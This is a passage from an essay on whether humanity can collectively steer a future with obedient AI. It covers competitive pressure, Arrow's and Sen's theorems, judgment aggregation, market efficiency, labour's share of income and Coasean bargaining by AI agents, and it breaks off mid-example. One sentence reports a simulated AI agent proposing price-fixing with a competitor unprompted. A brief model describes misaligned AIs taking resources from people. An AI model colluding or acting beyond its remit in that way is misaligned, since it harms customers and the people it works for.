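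Carlsmith admits that this example is a bit of a cheat, since he chose the opponent from all possible value systems. Locusts also might not win. One reader of the talk thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that defence is easier than attack in space. If it is, locusts could not take much from anyone else.

His other examples do not involve space travel. Someone who refuses to lie cannot copy a competitor who lies. Someone who cares about suffering may reject the most profitable way to run a farm or the most effective way to run an army. Someone who stops to think about whether a plan is right may lose to someone who doesn't. Obedient AI does not remove these disadvantages, because it will follow its owner's scruples.

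Locusts could also develop gradually. If a founder enjoys watching her company grow and takes nothing out of it, it will outgrow the company of a founder who spends the profits. Carlsmith thinks competition may reward people for valuing growth for its own sake. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formally models a similar process among AIs that grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so those that leave people less spread faster. AIs that leave people a larger share can keep up only if the expected penalty for taking more is at least as large as that share. The model concerns misaligned AI, but an obedient AI would have the same advantage if its owner told it to reinvest everything.

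### Equal shares of a result nobody wants

Even if none of these failures occurs and every group keeps its share of influence, the groups could still end up in a situation that none of them wants.

Suppose two countries each have resources worth 50 and compete for new territory worth 100, which is divided in proportion to what each spends on the race. If they split it peacefully, each has 50 + 50 = 100. But if neither spent anything, either could take nearly all of it by spending a little, so both spend. They settle at 25 each, where neither can gain by spending more or less. Each then has 25 + 50 = 75. Each matched the other's spending and kept its half of the total, but together they wasted a quarter of what they could have had.

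The invention of farming may be a historical example. Guive Assadi uses it in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* to illustrate what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers for territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Those who copied the farmers could keep their land, but they lost the way of life they had presumably wanted it for.

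One reply is that if human groups keep 99 per cent of influence in a flexible form, they can improve a bad result later, once they have better advice and more time. Forethought's essay describes how much they might gain by trading. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible in the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies within reach, and both would get almost everything they wanted. This is the strongest argument that constant shares are nearly enough, but it depends on whether the groups can make and keep such bargains.

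Whether keeping each group's share of influence is enough also depends on people still wanting the same things when they use that influence. Assadi argues that competition can change what people value, so a society that later gets the chance to choose its future may choose one its ancestors would have rejected. Forethought's essay grants that society could fail to bring about a future even if nearly everyone wanted it. And money may not restore some losses, such as the loss of a profession's last experts.

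Groups could ignore much of this pressure if they were easy to defend. Assadi counts a strong defensive advantage as one of three conditions that might allow humanity to choose its future, along with a world government and strong coordination among many actors. A community that nobody could conquer or buy out could stay poor and old-fashioned, because it would not have to copy its neighbours to survive. But being easy to defend would not solve problems the group shares with others, such as a polluted river.

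Christiano adds that a large coalition of humans doesn't have to copy a harmful strategy, because a majority can stop a minority from using it. That is a good answer to locusts, reckless gamblers and many of the other failures, but it requires coordination, which Taylor's proof did not. Each of the 99 groups can copy the unaligned AI without consulting anyone, but to stop it they have to agree that it is doing harm, decide what to do and share the burden, which each would prefer to leave to the others. Stopping a minority therefore already requires collective control. It also would not help the two countries in the race for territory, where there is no minority to stop.

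## Whether humanity can have a single set of goals

A majority can stop a reckless minority only if it agrees on what to do, and people whose own views are consistent may have no consistent view as a group. Suppose the world's people form three equal blocs that must choose a policy on powerful AI. They can let nobody build it for now (pause), let only approved companies build it (license), or let anyone build it (open).

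| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Pause | License | Open |
| Commercial | License | Open | Pause |
| Anti-monopoly | Open | Pause | License |

The cautious bloc fears accidents, so it wants as few developers as possible. The commercial bloc wants the benefits of AI, preferably under some rules. The anti-monopoly bloc fears concentrated power most of all, so it would rather nobody had powerful AI than have it limited to a few approved companies.

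Suppose humanity is divided into three equal blocs that disagree about whether to pause AI development, license it or open it. Two blocs prefer pausing to licensing, two prefer licensing to opening, and two prefer opening to pausing. Whichever policy humanity adopts, two thirds of its members will want to replace it with the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles of majority preference in 1785.

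Voting in rounds only hides the problem. If people first choose between pausing and licensing, pausing wins and then loses to opening. If they first choose between licensing and opening, licensing wins and then loses to pausing. The policy left out of the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some other procedure could turn individual rankings into a group ranking without this trouble. He proved that with more than two options, none can satisfy five conditions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in their modern form:

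- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- Social ordering: it always produces a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: no one person's preferences always prevail, whatever everybody else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

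Majority voting on pairs of options fails only the second condition. Independence is the hardest condition to grasp, and another voting method, the Borda count, violates it. Each bloc gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, so all three policies get 3 points. If the anti-monopoly bloc then learns that small firms will easily get licences and moves licensing up to second place, licensing has 4 points, opening 3 and pausing 2. Opening is now ahead of pausing, although no bloc has changed how it ranks those two.

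A good procedure may not have to avoid this. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that people's views of a third option are relevant if it is really on the ballot. But methods that use this information give people a reason to misreport their views. With licensing about to win, the anti-monopoly bloc could pretend that it still ranks licensing last and turn a defeat into a three-way tie. Few voters work out when such a trick will work, but an obedient AI could do so for all of them.

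Groups can sometimes rank options consistently despite Arrow's theorem. With two options, majority voting meets all the theorem's conditions. It also works once the anti-monopoly bloc has changed its mind, because licensing then beats each of the other policies by two blocs to one. All three blocs now see the policies as points on a scale from strict to permissive, and like a policy less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting gives a consistent ranking when an odd number of voters have preferences of this shape, which he called single-peaked. The middle voter's favourite ranks first.

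Views about AI may not fit on one scale, because some people fear accidents and others fear monopolies. Discussion might help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to a common scale, even if they still disagree about the best point on it.

Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to measure how strongly people prefer each outcome. Arrow considered only procedures that use rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. In a ranking, a mild preference counts as much as a desperate one. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a method that scores each outcome for each person and picks the outcome with the highest product of scores. If three people score one policy 9, 9 and 1 and another 6, 6 and 4, the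 first has the higher total, 19 against 16, but the second has the higher product, 144 against 81. The method therefore picks the second, which protects the person who would do badly under the first. It depends on honest scores, though, and people would have a reason to exaggerate.

Relaxing the demand for a consistent ranking helps less. Suppose a group that strictly prefers A to B and B to C must strictly prefer A to C, but can rank A equal to B and B equal to C without ranking A equal to C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions hold, some set of people will then each have a veto. If that set includes everyone, the group can prefer one policy to another only when nobody prefers the reverse. States that negotiate by consensus are in much the same position, so one government can hold up the rest.

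### Majorities that contradict themselves

People who agree completely on what they want can still fail to reach a consistent decision because they disagree about the facts. Suppose the three members of a public board all agree that they should deploy an AI system if and only if it is both safe and useful.

| | Is it safe? | Is it useful? | Deploy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | No | No |
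| Member 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The board will therefore deploy the system if it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes on the conclusion directly. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) call it the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*.

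They also describe a more extreme case. The workers at an employee-owned company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Two thirds accept each premise, yet everyone opposes the sacrifice because each third doubts a different premise.

Most members of a group can also support a conclusion even though most reject each ground for it. In an example from *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the last neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, but each ground has the support of only one. A regulator that had to withdraw any AI that was either unsafe or discriminatory could face the same difficulty.

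Contradictions can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, each by majority vote. By September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority may refuse. Different majorities will presumably make decisions about AI over decades.

List and Pettit proved that other voting methods share this weakness with majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. They require the group's judgments to be complete (it takes a position on every question), consistent, and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted). No procedure can guarantee this if it must also work for every combination of rational individual judgments, treat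 all people equally (anonymity), and satisfy systematicity. Systematicity means that the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on members' judgments of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

Real groups cope by giving up one of these demands. Members may talk until their views line up along a single scale, or let one person settle contradictions, as company directors often do. A group can also give up systematicity by voting only on the premises and accepting whatever follows. Another option is to take a position only when support is overwhelming. With k questions, the group will be consistent if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. For the board's three questions, that is more than two thirds. All three members would have to agree, so the board would have no opinion on safety, usefulness or deployment. With ten questions, a position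 would need the support of more than 90 per cent of members.

### Could humanity be an agent?

Some groups act on goals of their own. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* defines an agent as anything that has beliefs about how things are, has goals, and can act on its beliefs to pursue its goals. Companies and states can meet this definition. A group agent is a group organized to form and act on reasonably consistent goals and judgments of its own. Voting separately on every proposition cannot guarantee that consistency, so to be an agent, a group needs some other way to make decisions.

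A group that reasons from the premises will sometimes overrule its members. A board that does so deploys the AI system against the wishes of two out of three members, and a company that does so imposes a pay sacrifice that none of its owners wants. Making humanity more like an agent could therefore make its decisions less responsive to what people want, even if the procedure is democratic.

Humanity is not such an agent now. In *Abilities and Obligations*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins counts a group as an agent only if there is a commitment to making its beliefs and preferences fit together, and she treats it as agreed that humanity has no such commitment. *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* likewise finds it implausible that the world's population has anything like a company's decision structure. List points out that firms and states remain agents despite deep conflicts and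 power struggles among their members, so disagreement alone does not prevent humanity from being an agent. Humanity lacks an organization that turns its disagreements into decisions. The United Nations does this on some matters, but its member states keep most decisions about AI for themselves.

Collins argues that a group can have abilities without being an agent. Thousands of walkers can wear a path through a forest over the years without coordinating, although none of them could do it alone. Humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable in the same way. But Collins holds that such a group cannot make decisions, so the walkers never decide where the path should go. Similarly, humanity may be able to slow down AI, because the right combination of individual actions would do it, but have no way to decide to do so. On Collins's account, this could change, because a new commitment could create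 a group agent.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Letting people decide their own affairs and keeping collective decisions to a minimum may not avoid these problems, because doing so can conflict with what everyone wants. The economist Amartya Sen showed this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), which starts from the idea that society should let you have pink walls even if most people would prefer yours to be white.

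His best-known example concerns one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Lewd and Prude. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their full rankings as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

If each decides for himself whether to read the book, Prude will not, because he would rather nobody did. Lewd will, because he would rather read it than let it go unread. But both would prefer that Prude read it instead. Lewd enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort, and Prude would sooner endure the book than let Lewd enjoy it.

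Sen proved that no procedure can guarantee a consistent choice for every set of preferences while also respecting unanimous preferences and letting at least two people each decide one private matter.

This applies to individual control, which gives each principal the last word about an AI. The argument is the same if the novel is instead an AI companion that only one of the two people can have. Each person's AI obeys them, yet both people prefer an available alternative to the result. Individual control can therefore conflict even with a very weak form of collective control, in which people get whatever they unanimously prefer. Drivers in Braess's example slow one another down, whereas Lewd's reading affects Prude only because Prude minds it. More capable AI would not remove this conflict, because the conflict comes from people's preferences.

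One reply is that Lewd and Prude can make a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to, which leaves both better off. But Prude would still rather nobody read it, so he has a reason to stop reading once Lewd is gone. Somebody has to watch him to enforce the contract. Prude's AI could confirm that he finished every chapter, which would make the contract easier to enforce but his reading less private. It is also unclear whether people should be free to trade away such rights at all. According to Erasmo's historical review, *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal*, economists were debating Sen's result in 1971 and were still debating it in 1996.

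The philosopher Robert Nozick replied differently, arguing that Sen misdescribes rights. On this view, Lewd's right lets him read or not, as he likes, without requiring society to rank "Lewd reads" against "nobody reads". This removes the contradiction from the group's ranking, but Lewd still ends up with the book, and both he and Prude would still prefer a different outcome. Defenders of the reply can say this is no great loss, because Prude's distaste gives nobody a reason to interfere with Lewd.

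That argument is convincing for novels and pink walls, but it is harder to apply to AI because people disagree about which uses are private. Each of the 100 firms used its own permission to act and gained by delegating, but the damage fell on all the others.

It would also be risky to assume that people will not have such preferences about one another's lives. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that Pettit's account of freedom faces a version of Sen's paradox, and cannot easily escape it by limiting which preferences people may have. Pettit wants freedom not to depend on other people's goodwill, but if it avoids the paradox only when nobody is nosy, it seems to depend on just that.

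### Whether control needs a collective will

In 1982 the political scientist William Riker concluded from such theorems that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion. If he was right, it makes little sense to ask whether AI is taking humanity where it wants to go. In the example with three blocs, a majority always prefers some other policy to the current one, and a series of such changes leads back to the first policy. The test of whether outcomes move towards what people want then gives no clear answer. Choosing a fairer procedure does not solve the problem, because each bloc will favour the procedure that gives it the policy it wants. The real power may lie with whoever sets the agenda.

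Others think collective control needs only fair procedures whose results people can revise, and enough agreement about what to prevent, not a collective will. The example could include a fourth policy, which leads to an economy where people can no longer correct AI or switch it off. If all three blocs ranked that policy last, it would lose unanimously to each of the others, whatever the order of the votes. Humanity could therefore consistently reject one future without having a consistent favourite.

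This second view fits many of the clearest cases of the aggregation gap. All 4,000 drivers would rather travel for 65 minutes than 80, and all 100 firms would rather have 0 than −2. Arrow's theorem cannot explain why they don't get what they want, because they agree on what that is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen himself promoted a more hopeful "possibilist" reading of social choice theory. Much current work in the field is about finding the best procedure for a particular kind of decision.

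Revisable procedures have an advantage when views form a cycle, because a bloc that loses one vote can find allies for the next and so has a reason to keep taking part. But this works only while people can undo their decisions. If they open AI development to everyone, and thousands of groups copy a powerful model, no later vote can recall it. The order in which questions happened to come up could then permanently decide the outcome. A fair procedure might require broader support for irreversible steps than for reversible ones. It would also have to treat inaction as a choice, because a rule that requires a two-thirds vote to stop a technology but no vote to start it favors whoever moves first.

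People may also agree less than they seem to about what to prevent. The three blocs could all fear an economy that nobody can correct and still disagree about which policy would lead to it, or about how much growth to give up to make it less likely. Some people, like the "locusts" who value only expansion, might even want such an economy.

Even so, Riker's conclusion is too strong for the question about AI. The theorems make it doubtful that humanity can rank every possible future, but controlling one particular thing doesn't require a complete ranking. People who can't agree on how fast AI should advance might still agree to keep the means of stopping it.

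### A proposal to build collective choice into AI

People could use procedures of this kind in developing AI systems. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify points at which the public could decide whether to allow a given use at all, what data developers train on, how to label the data, what the system should aim for, which values it should follow, and whether it is ready for release. They use "collective control of AI" to mean bringing collective decisions into the development and use of AI systems, which is narrower than humanity's control over its future.

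Different decisions call for different methods. To set a maximum error rate, Bachmann and colleagues suggest procedures based on the median, the middle value. If five people propose limits of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 per cent, the median is 3 and the average is 4. If the last person demands 50 per cent to raise the limit, the average rises to 12 but the median stays at 3. Choosing the values for an AI's written constitution resembles electing a committee, and some methods for doing that give minorities fair representation. But Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on how to choose the measures and limits together in a way that guarantees fairness.

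For the design of the model, they suggest that people might mainly rule out unacceptable options and leave the rest to developers. One method they mention, the proportional veto core, gives larger groups more power to block options. With four options, it excludes an option if more than a quarter of people prefer all three others to it, more than half prefer the same two others, or more than three quarters prefer the same other one. Applied to the three blocs and their four policies, it would exclude only the economy that nobody can correct.

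Bachmann and colleagues also propose a way to test finished systems. They treat an AI as a function f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is a request, each P is one stakeholder's stated preferences, and Y is the answer. In their example, a chatbot advises school pupils on what to study, while education authorities, parents' associations and eight institutions each want it to answer differently. Equal treatment is not enough, because a chatbot that ignores all of them treats them equally. Stating a preference should also never leave a stakeholder worse off than staying silent. Since no complex AI will meet such a standard every time, testers could count how often it fails. They could also compare its answers with those it gives when it ignores everyone's preferences. If all the stakeholders prefer the answers that ignore their preferences, then taking those preferences into account has made things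 worse.

Bachmann and colleagues have not yet tried their framework on a real system. They leave open who counts as a stakeholder and how much weight each should have, although they want people to settle such questions democratically. Their model does not include the company that controls the AI, because that company chooses the function f. The company could also use technical requirements as an excuse to disregard the public, as Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge in the case of model design.

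Another difficulty is the assumption that each application is decided independently of the others. Voters can consider harm to outsiders when they authorize a particular use, but they may never vote on the combined effect of many authorizations. A country could approve AI for each of its hundred hospitals in turn, by a fair procedure every time, and end up with no hospital able to work without it. To control that result, people would also have to decide how many hospitals may adopt AI.

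## When markets of individually directed AI serve people's interests

People who cannot agree on a common goal can still buy different things in the same shop. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee, which people in rich countries can reliably buy even though the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it mostly act out of self-interest. If markets worked as well for everything else, people with obedient AI might get most of what they want without voting on it. Economists have worked out the conditions this would require.

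### Two theorems about markets

The first welfare theorem concerns a market in equilibrium, where prices have settled so that people want to buy exactly as much of each good as others want to sell. According to the theorem, the result is Pareto efficient, so nobody could gain without someone else losing, if four assumptions hold:

- Complete markets: people can trade everything they care about, including future deliveries and insurance against any event.
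- Price-taking: no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices.
- No externalities: nobody's choices affect others except through prices.
- No relevant hidden information: neither side of a deal knows something important that the other does not.

The theorem also assumes that people choose rationally and could always use a little more of something.

To prove this, suppose an economy's total income is $1,000 and some arrangement would make Anna better off and nobody worse off. Anna cannot afford her part of it, or she would have bought it already. Each other person's part must cost at least as much as that person now has to spend. If it cost less, they could have bought it and used the change to make themselves better off than they are. So the whole arrangement costs more than $1,000. But nothing the economy could produce is worth more than $1,000 at current prices, because every firm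 has already chosen its most profitable plan. The arrangement is therefore impossible.

An efficient result need not be fair. If one person owned everything, that would be efficient too, since any change would take something from her. Under the stricter conditions of the second welfare theorem, a market can reach any efficient outcome, including a fair one, if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way.

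One of those conditions is that firms do not keep getting more efficient as they grow. This fits AI badly, because a developer spends heavily to train a system but can then copy it for little more than the cost of computing power.

The redistribution also must not distort people's behaviour, so each person has to pay or receive a fixed sum whatever they do. A tax on wages fails this test because people can avoid it by working less. To set the right sums, a government would need to know how much each person is able to earn, but people who can earn a lot have a reason to hide it, and an obedient AI would help them do so.

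### What obedient AI would change

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives a hopeful account of how AI could improve markets. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an AI agent that compares offers, negotiates and checks that others keep their promises. Such an agent might know that its user would pay a fraction of a cent more for clean electricity, but only at off-peak hours. Krier follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that no central planner can have such knowledge, because it is scattered among millions of people and emerges only when they make choices. A market of these agents could use far more of it and would not need a central body to direct it.

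AI would bring real markets closer to the theorem. A buyer whose AI reads the whole contract is harder to mislead. With an AI's help, someone who is bad with money would choose more like the rational customer the theorem assumes. And if contracts cost almost nothing to write, people could trade things that are not worth the trouble today, such as insurance against rain on a single afternoon.

Some information would stay hidden, though, because sellers would also have AI to help them decide what not to reveal. Better information can even destroy a market. Health insurance works because nobody knows exactly who will fall ill. If AI could predict each person's illnesses, those who most needed cover might be unable to buy it at a price they could afford.

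Markets for the distant future would also remain incomplete. *Incomplete Markets* (1991), a handbook chapter, attributes this partly to people being unwilling or unable to make commitments far in advance.

 

A 20-year-old training as an interpreter might want insurance that pays her if AI takes over the profession. But her insurer would face everyone's claims at about the same time and might not be able to pay them, and people who are not yet born cannot buy a policy.

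AI may leave fewer buyers and sellers who have to take the market price as given. In the vending-machine simulation, one agent proposed fixing prices with a competitor although nobody had told it to. AI is also expensive to train and cheap to copy, which favours a few large suppliers. Externalities would remain unless people's AIs could settle them through private deals.

Satisfying more of the assumptions need not make people better off if some still fail, as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956. Suppose a town's cement company has a monopoly and charges high prices, so it sells little and pollutes little. If buyers' AIs break the monopoly, cement becomes cheaper, people build more, and the air gets dirtier. The town could be worse off even though its market has become more competitive.

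### Why markets are rarely efficient

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, argued that the conditions in their title describe "for practical purposes, all economies". They showed that markets with these flaws are rarely efficient, because some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off even if the flaws remained.

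A price change does not normally cause inefficiency. If coffee becomes more expensive, growers gain what drinkers lose. But when buyers lack information, a price change can also alter something they care about but cannot see. In one of Greenwald and Stiglitz's cases, sellers know the quality of what they offer but buyers know only the average, as when employers hire workers without being able to judge them individually. A seller who offers something better than average raises the average for every buyer, but has no reason to consider that benefit. Any small tax that raises average quality is therefore beneficial.

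Greenwald and Stiglitz test for efficiency by imagining that the government introduces a small tax, t, and compensates every household for any loss. If the government has money left over, R, the original outcome was not efficient. Starting from no tax, the effect on R is:

dR/dt = Π − B

Π is the change in firms' profits, and B is the change in the cost of keeping households as well off as before. Both include only effects that work through things like average quality or the risk of accidents. The outcome can be efficient only if Π equals B, which would usually be a coincidence.

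Their example of a tax on alcohol shows why a small tax can help. Drivers with insurance do not bear the full cost of their accidents, so they take too little care. A small tax leads people to give up only drinks they value barely more than the price, so they lose almost nothing, while the reduction in accidents is a real gain. As the tax rises, people give up drinks they value more. The government should stop raising it when the extra loss from forgone drinks equals the extra gain from fewer accidents.

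This weakens the case for a market without a steering body, since a body with the power to tax could nearly always improve on the market's outcome. But the improvement could be tiny, and governments might not make it. Greenwald and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote that they ignore politics, and that critics may say they have not shown that an improvement is actually possible. Krier objects that regulators have relied on Greenwald and Stiglitz's result without having the local knowledge to regulate well. His objection gives the optimist a better defence than the first welfare theorem does, because markets can be inefficient and still do better than a real government would. But the AI that informs buyers could also inform the tax authority.

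### Wishes weighted by wealth

Even if every assumption held, markets would respond to people's wishes only in proportion to the money people spend. Suppose people buy 60 per cent of an economy's output and organizations buy the other 40 per cent. AI then takes over almost all the work. Output grows, but people's share of spending falls to 5 per cent, and organizations spend the rest on things like computing centres.

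| Total output | People's share of demand | What people buy | What organizations buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 950 |
| 1,200 | 5% | 60 | 1,140 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 1,900 |

If output grows tenfold, people end up a sixth poorer. It has to grow more than twelvefold before they gain anything. If it grows twentyfold, they are two thirds richer but direct a much smaller share of the economy. Moving a tenth of their spending from meat to vegetables would have redirected 6 per cent of all production in the original economy, but would now redirect only 0.5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose economic influence.

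Being richer on average may not help people buy things whose supply cannot grow, such as land. If every buyer spends the same fraction of their budget on land, people's share of it falls from 60 to 5 per cent, however cheap phones and medicines become. This outcome is still Pareto efficient, because giving people more land would leave some organization with less.

Every AI in this example obeys, so humans are in charge of each organization. But if a company has to reinvest all its profits to keep up with its rivals, its directors have little choice about how to spend the money.

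Krier proposes that agents bargain over commercial matters, such as delivery routes, based on what people will pay, and that everyone has an equal vote on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. This is a sensible division, but somebody has to decide which matters are put to a vote, and that decision presumably shouldn't depend on what people will pay.

### Labour's share of income

Most people get their money from work, so labour's share of income gives some idea of how much economic influence they might lose. In the United States, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data reported in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026)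 shows that total income grew at an annual rate of 4.4 per cent after inflation that quarter, and profits rose by $206 billion from the previous quarter.

Workers are on track in 2026 to receive less than half of the country's income for the first time since 1929. A smaller share does not necessarily mean lower pay, because profits can grow faster than wages.

AI is also unlikely to explain most of the decline. In BEA's *Shares of gross domestic income*, labour's share fell from a peak of 58.4 per cent in 1970 to 51.7 per cent in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The fall of about 2 points since then is not unusual, as the share fell by 3.1 points between 2001 and 2006. A different official measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest level since the series began in 1947 (Crosby, *A new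 low for American workers*, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues described labour's share as remarkably stable at around 60 per cent for over a century, which no longer fits the American figures.

People receive profits as well as wages, through shares and pensions, so their share of income can be larger than labour's share. If enough people owned part of the companies that use AI, their incomes could keep pace even if wages fell to nothing. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income could keep people prosperous. Shares would also give people votes in how companies are run. But people who live on wages would have to buy shares while they still earned enough to save, or receive them from the government.

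Transfers could make people comfortable for much less money than it would take to preserve their influence. In the economy that has grown twentyfold, people have 100 and organizations have 1,900. Doubling what people have would cost 100, or about 5 per cent of the organizations' money. Restoring people's 60 per cent share of demand would cost 1,100, or 58 per cent. Like the tax on savers that Christiano suggests, such transfers would also require some collective control to begin with.

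### Getting what one wants and being able to change it

Efficiency measures how well an outcome satisfies people's wishes, regardless of who chose it. A planner who knew what everyone wanted could in principle produce the same efficient outcome as a market, without letting anyone else choose.

Markets give people more control than such a planner would, because they respond when people change their minds, as when a city's diners switch from steak to noodles. If nobody's choices affected anyone else, people might have nothing to decide together about what they want today, but they could still lose the ability to get what they want later.

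Suppose the farmers in a valley sell their land to a company that builds computing centres, at a price that pleases all of them. Twenty years later they want it back. The company's income has grown much faster than theirs, so it values the land at more than they can pay. Both the original sale and the company's refusal to sell can be efficient, and the company has cheated nobody, but the farmers' change of mind has no effect on how the valley is used.

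With complete markets, the farmers could have bought an option to take the land back. In the standard version of the theory, people can make all their trades at the start, covering every future date and event, and afterwards only carry out their contracts. So the farmers would have had to foresee, when they sold the land, that they might one day want it back.

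## Whether AI agents could bargain away the harms they cause to others

Nobody can write contracts in advance for every effect one person has on another, but people with capable AI might be able to write many of them as the effects arise. For example, a factory could agree to pay the people who breathe its smoke. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) explains why people would have good reason to make such agreements.

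### A rancher and a farmer

In Coase's example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy crops. Each additional steer does more damage than the one before.

| Steers in the herd | Total crop loss | Loss due to the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

Suppose each steer earns the rancher $2.50 and he has room for three. If the law makes him pay for the damage, he will keep two, because the third would earn $2.50 but do $3 of damage. If the law lets his cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the third steer removed, and the rancher will accept anything above $2.50. He will still keep the other two, because the farmer would pay at most $2 to have the second removed, less than the $2.50 it earns.

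The law therefore determines who pays whom, but either way the herd ends up at the size that leaves the two men with the most money between them. Coase concluded that harm is reciprocal. Protecting the crops harms the rancher, so the useful question is which loss is greater. Economists call the general claim the Coase theorem, although they disagree about what it says. According to Medema (2020), some accept versions that others consider demonstrably false.

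Coase called the example's assumption that bargaining costs nothing very unrealistic. Real bargains have transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other parties, agreeing on terms and enforcing the agreement. The deal over the third steer is worth only 50 cents to the two men together, so a lawyer's fee of a dollar would prevent it, and the law would then determine the size of the herd. Coase thought that when smoke affects a whole town, bargaining may cost so much that government regulation works better, though he also believed that economists generally overrated regulation.

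### A price for every street

The central idea of Krier's essay is that if transaction costs stop people from settling such conflicts, AI that negotiates for almost nothing could remove the obstacle. In one of his examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's agent announces a high price for diesel fumes. A truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, then either pays the residents a "clean air fee" or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, the agents drop the price to zero, whereas a ban on traffic would apply equally to her journey and the truck's.

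In Krier's housing example, a developer wants to put up an ugly building, and the developer's agent has to find a price that every homeowner nearby would accept. The building goes up only if the developer pays them that price. The agents of 10,000 poor residents could also band together instantly and demand a single price from a factory that wants to pollute more.

These prices would change as soon as people's wishes did, whereas a city council might take years to revise a noise limit. For local matters, outcomes would therefore follow what people want more closely.

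The idea receives public funding in Britain. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a government research agency, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is already making transaction costs collapse, and imagines a world of personal agents much like Krier's.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) agree in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could cut these costs dramatically, because software may soon find prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. Agents also don't get tired or impatient, so they could start haggling over a summer rental eighteen months ahead and keep dozens of negotiations going at once. An agent could ask an employer about maternity leave without revealing that its owner wants to know.

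But easier communication also causes harm. Shahidi and colleagues warn that job applications may flood employers, much as requests have begun to flood public offices. Sellers may respond to shrewder buyers by making their prices harder to compare. Charging for access, a remedy Coase would have recognized, can relieve some of this congestion. The internet company Cloudflare now lets websites charge AI agents for each visit, which works because a website can turn away an agent that doesn't pay. People usually can't keep out someone else's noise or smoke without the law's help.

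Today's agents are also uneven negotiators. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) let self-interested agents write their own contracts in a bargaining task and found that they did poorly in asymmetric settings. Agents bargaining over harms would have to settle disputes between parties as unequal as trucking companies and children with asthma. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers that were once too small to be worth negotiating with, which spreads an agent's mistakes across many more deals. Better models may well fix both problems, but several other obstacles would remain even if every agent negotiated perfectly.

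### Limits that each side keeps secret

Suppose a company wants to run trucks past a house at night, and the resident has the right to refuse. The noise would do her between $0 and $100 of harm, and the trips are worth between $0 and $100 to the company, with every amount equally likely. Each side knows only its own figure.

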